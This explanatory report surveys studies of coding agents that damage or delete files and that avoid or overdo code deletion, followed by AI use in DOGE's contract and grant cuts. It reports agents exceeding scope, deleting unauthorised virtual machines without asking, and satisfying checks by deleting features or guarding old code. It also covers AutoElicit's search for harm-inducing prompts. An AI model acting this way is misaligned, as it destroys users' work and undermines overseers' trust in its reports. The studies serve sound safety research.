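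### What 207 reported cases have in common

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking permission. Of the reports, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws.

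The group classed 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack an agent. The other 83 described weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. They measured harm only in the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row below leaves out reports that lacked the relevant information.

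| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote or otherwise damaged files by writing to them 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where the harm occurred | Outside the project 42% |
| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Recovery | Easy 31%, possible with substantial effort 29%, partial or total permanent loss 40% |

Overwriting was more common than deletion, so looking only for delete commands would miss much of the harm. An agent that replaces a file's contents with a placeholder erases the old contents, but the file's name is still there, so a quick look at the folder won't reveal the loss.

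The 42% figure helps explain why confining agents to a project can both protect users and get in their way. Agents often have a legitimate reason to touch files outside the project, such as a program's settings or a shared set of tools. In one report, an agent meant to fix a missing file removed the whole set of programming tools. Other reports described sandboxes that blocked tests and builds. When a command fails in the sandbox, many products offer to run it again without protection, and repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off.

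The figures on noticing are weaker evidence about deletions than they look, because an unnoticed deletion would normally produce no report. Security researchers wrote the reports in which users never noticed, and these typically involved secretly copied passwords or keys. The deleted tax folder from the start of this report would have entered the study only if someone had found the zeros in January, traced them to the agent and posted about it. The true share of late discoveries could therefore be well above 10%.

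Zhong and colleagues also excluded reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. This makes sense for a study of misuse, but it leaves out cases where an agent deletes exactly what the user named and breaks something that relied on it. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about agents exceeding their instructions but little about hidden dependencies.

The reports can't establish a rate of harm per task either, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. There were 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but if people had used Claude Code for twice as many tasks as Codex, Claude Code would have had the lower rate of reports. The numbers also depend on how many users post publicly when something goes wrong.

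#### Mistaken commands and mistaken goals

The researchers looked for causes in all 290 reports, and a report could have several. The model took a wrong action in 130. In 76 of these it pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it went beyond the scope of the request. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code.

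Incorrect tool use contributed to 27 reports, or about 9%. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but didn't mark the character as part of a name, so the computer deleted the home directory. The HOME and junction deletions happened after the study's cut-off date, but they would fit best in this category. Such mistakes can wipe a whole drive, but far more reports involved an agent that had misunderstood or exceeded its task.

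Clear instructions did not reliably prevent harm. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction. In 28, the model no longer had the instruction because the product had dropped it when shortening a long conversation. Making the model more careful would not be enough to solve the second problem.

Many products also filter commands by matching their text against lists of safe and dangerous patterns. A filter that blocks the usual delete command can miss the same deletion written in Python. The text of a command also doesn't show whether $HOME stands for a temporary folder or a person's files, which is a problem both for the filter and for a user reading the command in an approval prompt.

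Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent which files changed after each command and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so only the user's final review could have caught them. Showing agents what they have done is a promising remedy for path mistakes in particular, because an agent can see that a test cleanup removed thousands of live files even if it didn't understand junctions beforehand.

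### Searching for harmless requests that lead to harm

Public reports reveal a failure only after it has harmed someone. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoElicit, a system for finding such failures in advance. It tests *computer-use agents*, which operate a computer's desktop and applications much as a person would.

AutoElicit starts with a harmless task from OSWorld, a collection of realistic computer tasks. A language model proposes a plausible harm based on the task and the state of the computer. It then makes a small change to the request that might make this harm more likely, such as leaving out a safety requirement or giving the agent more freedom to decide. The agent attempts the task, an automatic evaluator examines what it did, and AutoElicit uses the result to revise the wording and try again. Every version of the request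 has to remain realistic and harmless.

In one example, a user asked for an account with limited access to a server. The agent changed a setting for the whole server, which let every user log in with a password and made the server easier to attack.

Starting from 361 altered requests, AutoElicit found wording that led Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to cause harm in up to 72.5% of those involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. People checked 117 of the requests that caused harm, and many of these also led other leading agents to cause harm.

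These percentages measure how often a search succeeded, and ordinary use would cause harm much less often. Suppose an agent does harm on one wording in 20. A user who asks once faces a 5% risk, but a search that tries 20 independent wordings has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of finding at least one that leads to harm. The search is useful because it shows that harmful wordings exist and can look normal.

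The experiments by Qu and colleagues are better evidence of how much wording matters. In them, Claude Code exceeded its scope more often when the prompt no longer stated that scope. AutoElicit reports that this kind of weakness extends beyond a few hand-written prompts.

Jones and colleagues count harm only when the agent's written reasoning shows that it misread what the user wanted and was working towards the harmful action. They deliberately exclude ordinary mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save" when the agent understands that the user wants to keep a file. Deleting the real home directory while trying to delete a temporary one would therefore not count.

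They expect better general capabilities to fix ordinary mistakes, so they focus on failures that might persist. A more capable model probably makes fewer mistakes per command, but people give capable agents longer tasks and wider access, so the total damage could still rise. The reports of path mistakes by GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.6 show that the problem continued through several generations of OpenAI's models, but not whether it became more or less frequent.

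### Training agents not to overwrite a user's work

OpenAI has trained its coding models against one kind of destructive action since at least November 2025, when it described the method in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*. It warned that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous commands. It had also noticed that its models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task.

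The remedy uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. While the model works, a simulated user makes edits that conflict with the model's, and the model earns a reward if it leaves the user's edits in place. OpenAI used the same method for GPT-5.3-Codex and added instructions for the agent to ask the user about conflicts before continuing.

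A separate test measures how well models preserve the user's changes and avoid destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for four models, along with results from a harder test in which the model has to undo its own changes after a long task while keeping the user's. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes changes perfectly | Preserves the user's work while undoing |
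|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the original test but worse on both parts of the harder one. It had learned not to revert a user's edits, but evidently not how to separate its own work from the user's when it had to revert something. OpenAI then trained its models directly on that task. GPT-5.5 did much better, but it still failed to preserve the user's work in a large share of these deliberately difficult cases.

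The next generation did worse at avoiding overwrites. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 on this measure, while the three GPT-5.6 models, from largest to smallest, score 0.83 (Sol), 0.81 (Terra) and 0.73 (Luna). OpenAI had previously tested and released its models with extra instructions to be cautious. It dropped these for GPT-5.6 and relied on training, so that the models could work more independently. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, approved of building the protection into the model but called overwrite avoidance "a scary place to see performance going backwards".

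OpenAI also reported how often each model finished the task correctly without overwriting anything it should have kept. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. This combined score is useful because a model could avoid every overwrite by doing nothing. Still, Sol's success on other tasks doesn't help a user whose work it overwrites.

#### Why this training can miss path mistakes

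The training rewards a model for leaving the user's edits alone, which it can learn to do when it recognises them as the user's. In the HOME deletions, the model was rightly trying to remove a temporary directory it had set up itself, but it gave the computer the wrong location. There was no conflicting edit to give it a reason to stop.

The same applies to the Python cache folders, which Python can rebuild. GPT-5.3-Codex had received the training and scored 0.88 on the test, but neither would have taught it how two Windows programs interpret a quotation mark. OpenAI could extend the method by adding junctions, changed variables and awkward file names to the training tasks, and by rewarding models that check where a path leads, but this would only cover the problems its engineers had thought of.

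OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) describes another kind of failure, which the company's own monitoring found before the general release. An employee had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger one. When Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. Checking the path again wouldn't have helped, because the model could already see that the names didn't match and needed to stop and ask.

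OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-5.5 by having each continue recordings of real internal coding work, with another model simulating the computer's responses. Sol was more likely to take actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI said the absolute rates were low and attributed the increase partly to Sol's greater persistence. It advised users to supervise Sol's coding work, especially on long tasks.

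A later model, GPT-6 Astra, appears to do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that it was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. The tests used realistic browsing and workplace settings. They covered more kinds of harm than the overwrite test, including unauthorised purchases and attempts to get around restrictions, so the overall improvement does not show how much safer the model is when it deletes a folder.

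## Removing obsolete code

Programmers can usually recover deleted code from version control, but knowing which lines to delete is harder. Any part of a program can call code in another part, so an agent that removes a function may break a feature several files away. Coding agents make this mistake, and they also fail to remove obsolete code.

### Why old code stays and how it can still run

When programmers replace a feature, they often keep the old version for a while in case the new one fails, and then move on to other work. Leaving the old code alone takes no immediate effort, but deleting it means working out what else uses it.

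A common example is the *feature flag*, a switch that turns some of a program's behaviour on or off. A company can use one to show a new checkout page to a few customers, then to everyone, and to switch back if the page fails. Once everyone has the new page, programmers are supposed to delete the flag and the old page's code. But *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) explains that flags are easy to add and easy to forget. Months later, nobody may remember why a flag exists or who owns it. In Kubernetes, a program for running software across many machines, developers added 603 flags in about eight and a half years and removed 448. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 days in GitLab's code.

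Obsolete code can run again if current code can still reach it. A function may call it only under a rare condition. A program may also read the name of the function to call from a settings file, in which case searching the code for calls to that function finds nothing.

A forgotten flag activated obsolete code at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, Knight had stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when it had completed a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

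In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old flag to switch the new code on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

These trades could not have happened if Knight had deleted Power Peg from every server, as it had meant to. Keeping old code is therefore not always the cautious choice. The 2005 change had broken Power Peg, but nobody found out for seven years because nothing ran it.

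### RepoClean: finding obsolete code in 34 projects

In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find and remove obsolete code scattered across a project. They built 200 tasks from 34 popular Python projects and gave them to seven models in November 2026.

The group needed projects in which it knew exactly which code was obsolete, so it put back code that developers had already deleted:

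1. It compared a project's current version with an older one, up to 750 saved changes earlier.
2. It found places where developers had deleted code without writing anything in its place.
3. It inserted those lines back into the current version, 100 to 600 of them per task.
4. It ran the project's *tests*, small programs that check whether parts of the software work. It kept the task only if at least one file of tests that had passed now failed.

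One example comes from Jedi, a tool that helps programmers write Python. When its developers dropped support for Python 2, an outdated version of the language, they deleted a function that converted Python 2 text, along with two lines elsewhere that called it. The group's method restores the function and the calls, but not the line that recorded which version of Python was running, because that line was outside any function. The restored code depends on the missing line, so it would cause an error when it ran.

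Agents were told that somebody had reintroduced remnants of an older version. They had an hour to remove the remnants and restore the affected behaviour without changing anything else. They could not see the tests used to score their work.

#### Three measures of success

*Deletion coverage* is the share of the reinserted lines that the agent deleted. *Recovery* is the share of the broken test files that pass again afterwards. A task counts as *resolved* only if every test file passes at the end.

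Suppose a task contains 200 reinserted lines, which break four of the project's ten test files. An agent deletes 150 of the lines and gets three of the four files passing, but also breaks one of the six that already passed.

- Deletion coverage is 150 ÷ 200 = 75%.
- Recovery is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%.
- The task is unresolved, because two test files fail.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, deleted 76.2% of the obsolete lines but resolved only 23% of the tasks. The weakest model resolved two of 200 tasks. GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks that required deleting more lines or editing more files.

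A large gap between coverage and resolution is unsurprising when one mistake can make a whole task fail. If a task had ten separate remnants and an agent handled each correctly 90% of the time, it would get all ten right in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰).

#### Repairing one thing and breaking another

A *regression* is something that worked before a change and fails after it. Yuan and colleagues could look for regressions in 113 tasks, because in the other 87 the reinserted code had already made every test file fail. All seven models caused regressions. Of the 791 attempts at these tasks, 115 (about one in seven) broke a test file that had been passing.

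In 72 of those 115 attempts, the agent also repaired at least one broken test file. A user who saw only the repair would think the cleanup was going well. The true number of regressions may be higher. A test file counts as failing if any test in it fails, so an agent that broke another test in an already failing file would not have added to the count.

The model Kimi K3 caused one regression while working on explainshell, a program that explains computer commands. It deleted a method (a function belonging to a particular kind of object) as obsolete and wrote a test to confirm that the method no longer existed. That test passed, but one of the project's own test files, which had passed before, failed because the method was missing.

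Kimi's test could show only that the method was gone. To find out whether removing it was safe, Kimi would have had to run the parts of explainshell that might use it and check that they still worked.

#### How far the results apply

All the tasks are in Python because the group's method for extracting deleted code works only on that language. Tests are the only measure of whether the software works, so an agent could break an untested feature without lowering its score.

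Artificially reinserting code makes the tasks easier than ordinary cleanup in one way, because every task includes code that makes a test fail. Most obsolete code in a working program causes no visible trouble, so an agent looking for it would have no error to follow.

The tasks are harder than everyday cleanup in other ways. The group removed each project's Git history, which programmers normally use to see when a line was last changed and why. It also hid the test files that passed on the clean version, so agents could not use them to catch their own regressions. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would succeed in everyday cleanup, where it would usually have both the history and the tests.

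### Models that avoid deleting

The group also ran 40 of the tasks on three models with a different instruction. This one said the project was not working correctly and asked the agent to fix it, without mentioning obsolete code.

| Model | Coverage, asked to clean up | Coverage, asked to repair | Recovery, asked to clean up | Recovery, asked to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.4% | 37.2% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
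| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.8% | 32.7% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

Deletion coverage fell by 28 to 37 percentage points, meaning the agents left far more of the obsolete code behind. Recovery, the share of broken test files they got working, changed much less. GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 15% of the tasks under either instruction, so a task can count as resolved even if obsolete code remains.

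Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) call this tendency *deletion avoidance* in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*. They first looked for it in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests to check whether a model's repair works. They compared five models' repairs with those by the projects' developers. In 197 tasks that all five models solved, the models left in place an average of 28% to 35% of the lines that the developers had deleted.

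The models had usually found the right file, but they often kept the old code and added a condition to bypass it, a pattern the group calls Guard-and-Go. Suppose a shop's program rounds every price to whole pounds, and a customer reports that a price in euros is wrong. The developer deletes the rounding step because no price should be rounded. A model instead adds a rule to skip rounding for euros, so prices in pounds are still wrong. If the tests cover only euros, both repairs pass. Guard-and-Go accounted for 29% of the repairs that passed.

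To see how much the tests were missing, the group took 34 tasks in which deletion was a large part of the developer's repair and added a check that failed if the main piece of deleted code was still there. Four newer models made 136 attempts, of which 63.2% passed the original tests but only 41.9% also passed the new check. The difference is best read as the share of repairs that left the code in place. Some of these may have been acceptable, since the check treats the developer's choice as a requirement and there may be several good ways to repair a fault.

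#### CanItDelete

Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a set of 200 Python and JavaScript tasks, to test deletion on its own. Each task gives a model one complete file and a short request to remove something, which always requires deleting lines in at least three separate places and never requires adding any. They deliberately chose difficult examples.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the twelve models, completing 79% of the tasks, and the weakest completed 18%. In about 70% of all failures, the model left behind some of the code it should have removed. In the rest, it removed all of that code but also made an unwanted change, most often deleting too much.

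Every CanItDelete request already asked for a removal, and explicitly telling models not to use workarounds changed success by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal in RepoClean, where the repair instruction did not ask for a removal. Together, the results suggest that users who want obsolete code removed should ask for that, but that asking more forcefully won't help much.

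Giving models the exact lines to delete helped more. Claude Opus 4.8 then succeeded on 97.7% of the tasks it was tested on. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 80.5% because it still made changes outside the marked lines.

Reducing incomplete deletions can increase unwanted changes. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of tasks with incomplete deletions fell from 114 to 20, but the number in which the model removed the target and also made an unwanted change rose from 14 to 32. Training a small model on about 12,800 examples of deletion had a similar effect. The model learned to delete more readily, but only partly learned where to stop. Incomplete deletions fell from 80.4% to 66.5% of tasks and success rose from 6.5% to 13.7%, but excessive deletions also rose, from 10.6% to 16.8%.

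### Deleting a feature to remove its fault

Agents can readily delete new code even if they hesitate to delete old code. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) studied this using *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that other programmers can review before adding them to a project. Each one added a small feature. Wynter planted faults in 25 of them and left another five without faults. Most of the faults broke a project's own rules, such as a rule that code for storing data must not rely on code for the website.

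Three Claude models reviewed each pull request five times and fixed any problems they found. An agent could resolve a rule violation by rewriting the code or by deleting the new file, which also removed the feature. The largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, removed the feature in 44 of its 125 attempts on the faulty pull requests.

Fable's success rate depends on whether those deletions count as repairs. It removed the fault in 80% of its attempts, but removed it while keeping the new files in only 45%. It also deleted the feature in five of its 25 attempts on pull requests that had no fault.

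Wynter then gave the agents reports from CodeAssure, a commercial program that checks code against a project's rules. The reports listed each violation's location and what its repair should achieve. CodeAssure also has a *deletion check*, which warns the agent if a file that the pull request added has disappeared or no longer contains any code. Wynter ran the experiment with this check on and off. The table shows how many of 125 attempts ended with the feature removed.

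| Model | No reports | Reports, deletion check off | Reports, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Haiku and Sonnet still deleted features when they knew exactly where the fault was, but the deletion check largely stopped this. The check also raised the share of attempts that repaired the fault while keeping the feature and leaving code that could still be built, from 54% to 69% for Haiku and from 70% to 90% for Sonnet. Fable's share rose from 85% to 93%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The check made each attempt 13% to 42% more expensive, partly because agents more often needed a second try.

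The check detects only missing or emptied files. It missed 21 Python repairs, across all versions of the experiment, in which the agent kept the file but deleted the behaviour that the pull request had added to it. Wynter suggests extending the check to individual functions.

Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, which is a reason for caution about the product's overall performance. The comparison with the deletion check on and off is more convincing than the comparison with no reports, because the agents had the same instructions and number of tries in both conditions.

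These results are compatible with a tendency to avoid deleting code. Ebrahimi's group mostly studied established code, which other parts of a program may rely on. The files that Wynter's agents deleted were new, so deleting them was less likely to break anything else. In both studies, agents also tended to make changes that satisfied the most obvious check. Adding a condition around old code can make the tests pass, and deleting a new file makes a rule violation disappear.

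### DoorDash's system for removing feature flags

DoorDash, an American delivery company, uses agents to remove old feature flags from its software. Chandratre and Datar (2026), who built the system there, describe it in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The company had more than 56,000 flags and was creating about 2,300 a month. In May 2026, 1,659 of its flags were out of date. The company estimates that an engineer needs one to two hours to remove a flag.

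DoorDash treats a flag as out of date if nobody has changed it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, nobody has already retired it, and it is not on a list of exceptions. A program looks for such flags every day and opens a ticket for each one, assigned to the person who created it. The removal then goes through these steps:

1. An agent reads the ticket and looks up the flag's current setting in the live system.
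2. It searches the code for every use of the flag, then reports which setting it proposes to keep and which files will change.
3. An engineer checks the proposed setting.
4. A second agent, working in a separate copy of the project, makes that setting permanent. It deletes the flag and the code that can no longer run, and updates the tests.
5. The agent builds the program, runs the tests, and checks that they exercise at least 95% of the changed lines. It also runs a program that looks for common coding mistakes.
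6. It opens a pull request, which an engineer reviews.

Looking up the live setting matters because the code alone can be misleading. Suppose a new checkout page is off by default in the code, but the live system has turned it on for everyone. An agent that read only the code would make "off" permanent and delete the page that every customer was using. The code doesn't show that customers depend on the new page, but DoorDash has a record of it elsewhere.

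Chandratre and Datar examined the 50 most recent removals as of April 2026. Engineers accepted 31 as they were and 14 after a revision. An engineer had to make significant corrections to the other five. On average, a removal took the agent 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79.

All five failures involved long chains of functions that passed the flag's value from one to the next. The agent removed most of the obsolete code but missed one or two functions in the chain. Engineers accepted all six removals of simple flags on the first attempt.

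The developers observed no bugs or regressions from any of the 50 removals. This is encouraging, but even if each removal independently had a 6% chance of causing a regression, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 50. The paper also does not report how long anyone watched for problems afterwards, so a fault in code that runs once a year could have gone unnoticed.

Six of the 14 revisions were due to incorrect changes to tests, according to the paper's breakdown by difficulty, although its summary attributes them to leftover code. The engineer's review is important partly because someone other than the agent needs to check its edits to the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes.

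### Why a narrow target is easier

DoorDash's agents edited the code with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, yet engineers accepted 62% of their removals on the first attempt. This rate is not directly comparable to the success rates in RepoClean, whose tasks were larger and scored differently. But DoorDash's agents also had much more information.

| | RepoClean | DoorDash |
|---|---|---|
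| What to remove | Unnamed remnants scattered across a project | One named flag and the code it makes unreachable |
| What to keep | The agent infers it from the current code | The live system records it and an engineer confirms it |
| Tests for checking the work | The tests that decide the score are hidden | The agent must run the project's tests |
| After the first attempt | No further attempt | An engineer reviews it and can ask for a revision |

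An agent removing a flag can trace the flag's name through the code and, once it knows which setting to keep, work out which branches will never run again. An agent looking for obsolete code in general must first judge whether each piece still has a purpose, which the code itself may not show.

*Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026) supports the idea that deciding what to remove is the hard part. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues collected 387 real cases in which developers had removed or replaced logging code, the lines that make a program record what it is doing. They then asked agents to make the changes without telling them which lines to remove. Between 95.6% and 100% of the results passed basic validity checks, but only 11.1% to 19.6% removed the same logging code as the developers and left unrelated code alone.

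Some of the other results may have been reasonable, since developers can disagree about which records are useful. However, showing agents the developers' discussions or their descriptions of the change raised the match rate by about 9 to 11 percentage points. The agents could already edit the code but needed to know what the developers were trying to achieve.

Other companies have automated well-defined removals. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes an agent that looks for unused code in one project every day, checks that removing it breaks nothing and opens a pull request for a person to review. Meta has a system that deletes unused code and data on a much larger scale.

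Even a narrow target can have a hidden dependency. Some flags are *kill switches*, which engineers use to turn off a feature in an emergency. A kill switch may go unchanged for years because nothing has gone wrong, so under DoorDash's 90-day rule it looks the same as a forgotten flag. The list of exceptions can protect it, but only if someone has added it. Otherwise, an engineer checking the agent's proposal has to recognise what the flag is for, which its live setting doesn't show.

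## AI used to choose which government contracts and grants to cancel

The text of a government contract rarely names the people who rely on the work, so nobody can search for them the way an agent removing a feature flag can search the code for everything that mentions it. A contract for servicing a hospital machine describes the machine and the price, but not the doctors who would have to send patients elsewhere if the machine broke down.

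In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that President Trump created to cut federal spending, used AI to look for contracts and grants to cancel. The AI models only produced labels and explanations, so they were not agents, and people did the cancelling. But those people's goal was to make cuts, and they had little time. An executive order of 26 February gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants.

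### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to former members of the US armed forces and has about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, started work there for DOGE on 17 March 2025. ProPublica (2025), a news organisation that obtained his code, reports that he finished the first version of a contract-sorting tool on his second day, using AI to help write it. He labelled contracts that the VA could supposedly do without "MUNCHABLE". The tool worked in three steps:

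1. It took the first 10,000 characters of a contract, or about 2,500 words.
2. An older OpenAI model extracted details such as the supplier, the service and the total value.
3. The model used the same opening text to decide whether the contract was munchable.

Lavingia then gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top.

ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces much of the prompt, the written instructions to the model. In it, Lavingia ranked services by their distance from the patient. Lavingia told the model to keep direct care, such as bedside nursing, and consultants whose work the VA needed and could not do itself. The model was told to flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", anything that employees could easily do in-house, and a long list of "soft services".

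A contract's distance from the patient is a poor measure of its importance. A nurse may need patient records that depend on a working network, which in turn depends on an internet contract. Cancelling that contract could interrupt care even though it is several layers removed from the patient. The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices because of this distance, and arguably followed its instructions in doing so.

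The instructions also conflicted. Lavingia told the model to keep "maintenance of critical medical equipment" but to flag "healthcare technology management", which is many hospitals' term for maintaining medical equipment.

The model itself made other mistakes, reporting that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page or had an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were in public databases, and even without those, so many identical values should have been an obvious warning.

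In one case, the model found none of the details it was supposed to extract, but it treated the contract as administrative support and flagged it anyway. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The contract itself described the lifts as critical safety devices, but the model had evidently not seen that passage.

Lavingia revised the prompt after reviewing earlier results. ProPublica found that the corrections dealt only with contracts the model had failed to flag, not with useful contracts it had flagged by mistake.

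#### How many contracts the VA cancelled

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655, according to ProPublica. Reporters could match at least two dozen cancelled contracts to the tool's list. One covered maintenance of a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, another covered blood sample analysis for a research project, and a third covered tools to measure and improve nursing care.

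Two dozen is a minimum, because lawmakers said the VA's lists of cancellations were incomplete and inaccurate. But it isn't clear that the VA cancelled those contracts because of the tool. Even if all 655 cancelled contracts had been on the tool's list, the VA would have kept about two-thirds of the contracts the tool flagged.

That is consistent with the replies from Lavingia and the VA, although the VA may not have reached some contracts yet. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said VA staff had corrected the wrong values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that the VA would not cancel services to veterans,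 or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan.

Some employees described a much weaker review. Before Lavingia arrived, when DOGE chose contracts to cancel, staff sometimes had only hours to defend them. One internal email limited each defence to 255 characters, which was enough to say that a service was essential but left little room to explain who used it and what would stop without it. It is not known whether the people who reviewed Lavingia's list worked under the same limits.

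### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives and education in subjects such as history and literature. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholars' and writers' organisations sued, and the case revealed the government's emails and spreadsheets. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) contains the federal judge's account of what happened and her ruling.

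NEH staff first rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or not applicable, based on its connection to subjects that Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those rated not applicable. A spreadsheet that the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) lists among the court exhibits contains 1,162 grant descriptions that he submitted.

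Fox asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to answer yes or no with an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and later said he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation summarised the project and added "#DEI" without connecting the two. It also answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they could provide insight into Jewish thought, and for a plan to digitise African-American newspapers from California, because it preserved "underrepresented voices".

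ChatGPT was asked only about grants that staff had already cleared, so its mistakes could add to the cancellations but never reduce them. If a model wrongly answers yes for 5% of 1,000 unrelated grants, it puts 50 of them at risk. It can't correct the rating of a grant that staff have wrongly rated high, because it never reviews that grant.

#### Reviewers without knowledge or authority

People were involved at every stage. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh chose which grants to cancel, but they read only the short descriptions in the spreadsheet, not the applications. Neither had worked in government, managed grants or assessed humanities research before. A panel of experts, the agency's staff and an advisory council normally review an NEH grant application before the chair decides.

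Michael McDonald, the acting chair, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and no one who knew much about the grants had the power to stop the cancellations. DOGE staff then sent out the cancellation notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

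Many grants were also cancelled regardless of ChatGPT's answers. DOGE's lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the Biden administration were kept. Many of those cancelled had no DEI label. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate", so for many grants, being awarded under President Biden was enough reason to cancel them.

#### The ruling

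On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the mass cancellation was unlawful because it violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and because DOGE had no legal authority to choose or cancel the grants. The government had tried to blame ChatGPT for any discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to the law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*. She also compared the defence to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

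McMahon wrote in the ruling that once a grant had the DEI label, it made no difference whether the label was correct. The government would have acted just as unlawfully if ChatGPT had made no mistakes.

### What a better model would fix

Some of the worst choices in the two reviews were made because of what people had asked the model to look for, and others because it lacked facts, though critics of both reviews often focused on the AI's errors.

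| Example | Main fault | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts wrongly valued at $34 million | The model's reading | Yes, although looking up the values would be simpler |
| Plastics history labelled DEI | The model's reading | Yes |
| Internet service flagged as munchable | The definition of waste | Only if it questioned the definition |
| African-American newspapers labelled DEI | The definition of what to cut | Probably not, because the question covered any connection |
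| Ceiling-lift maintenance flagged | Missing information, then a guess | Partly, because it could say that it didn't know |
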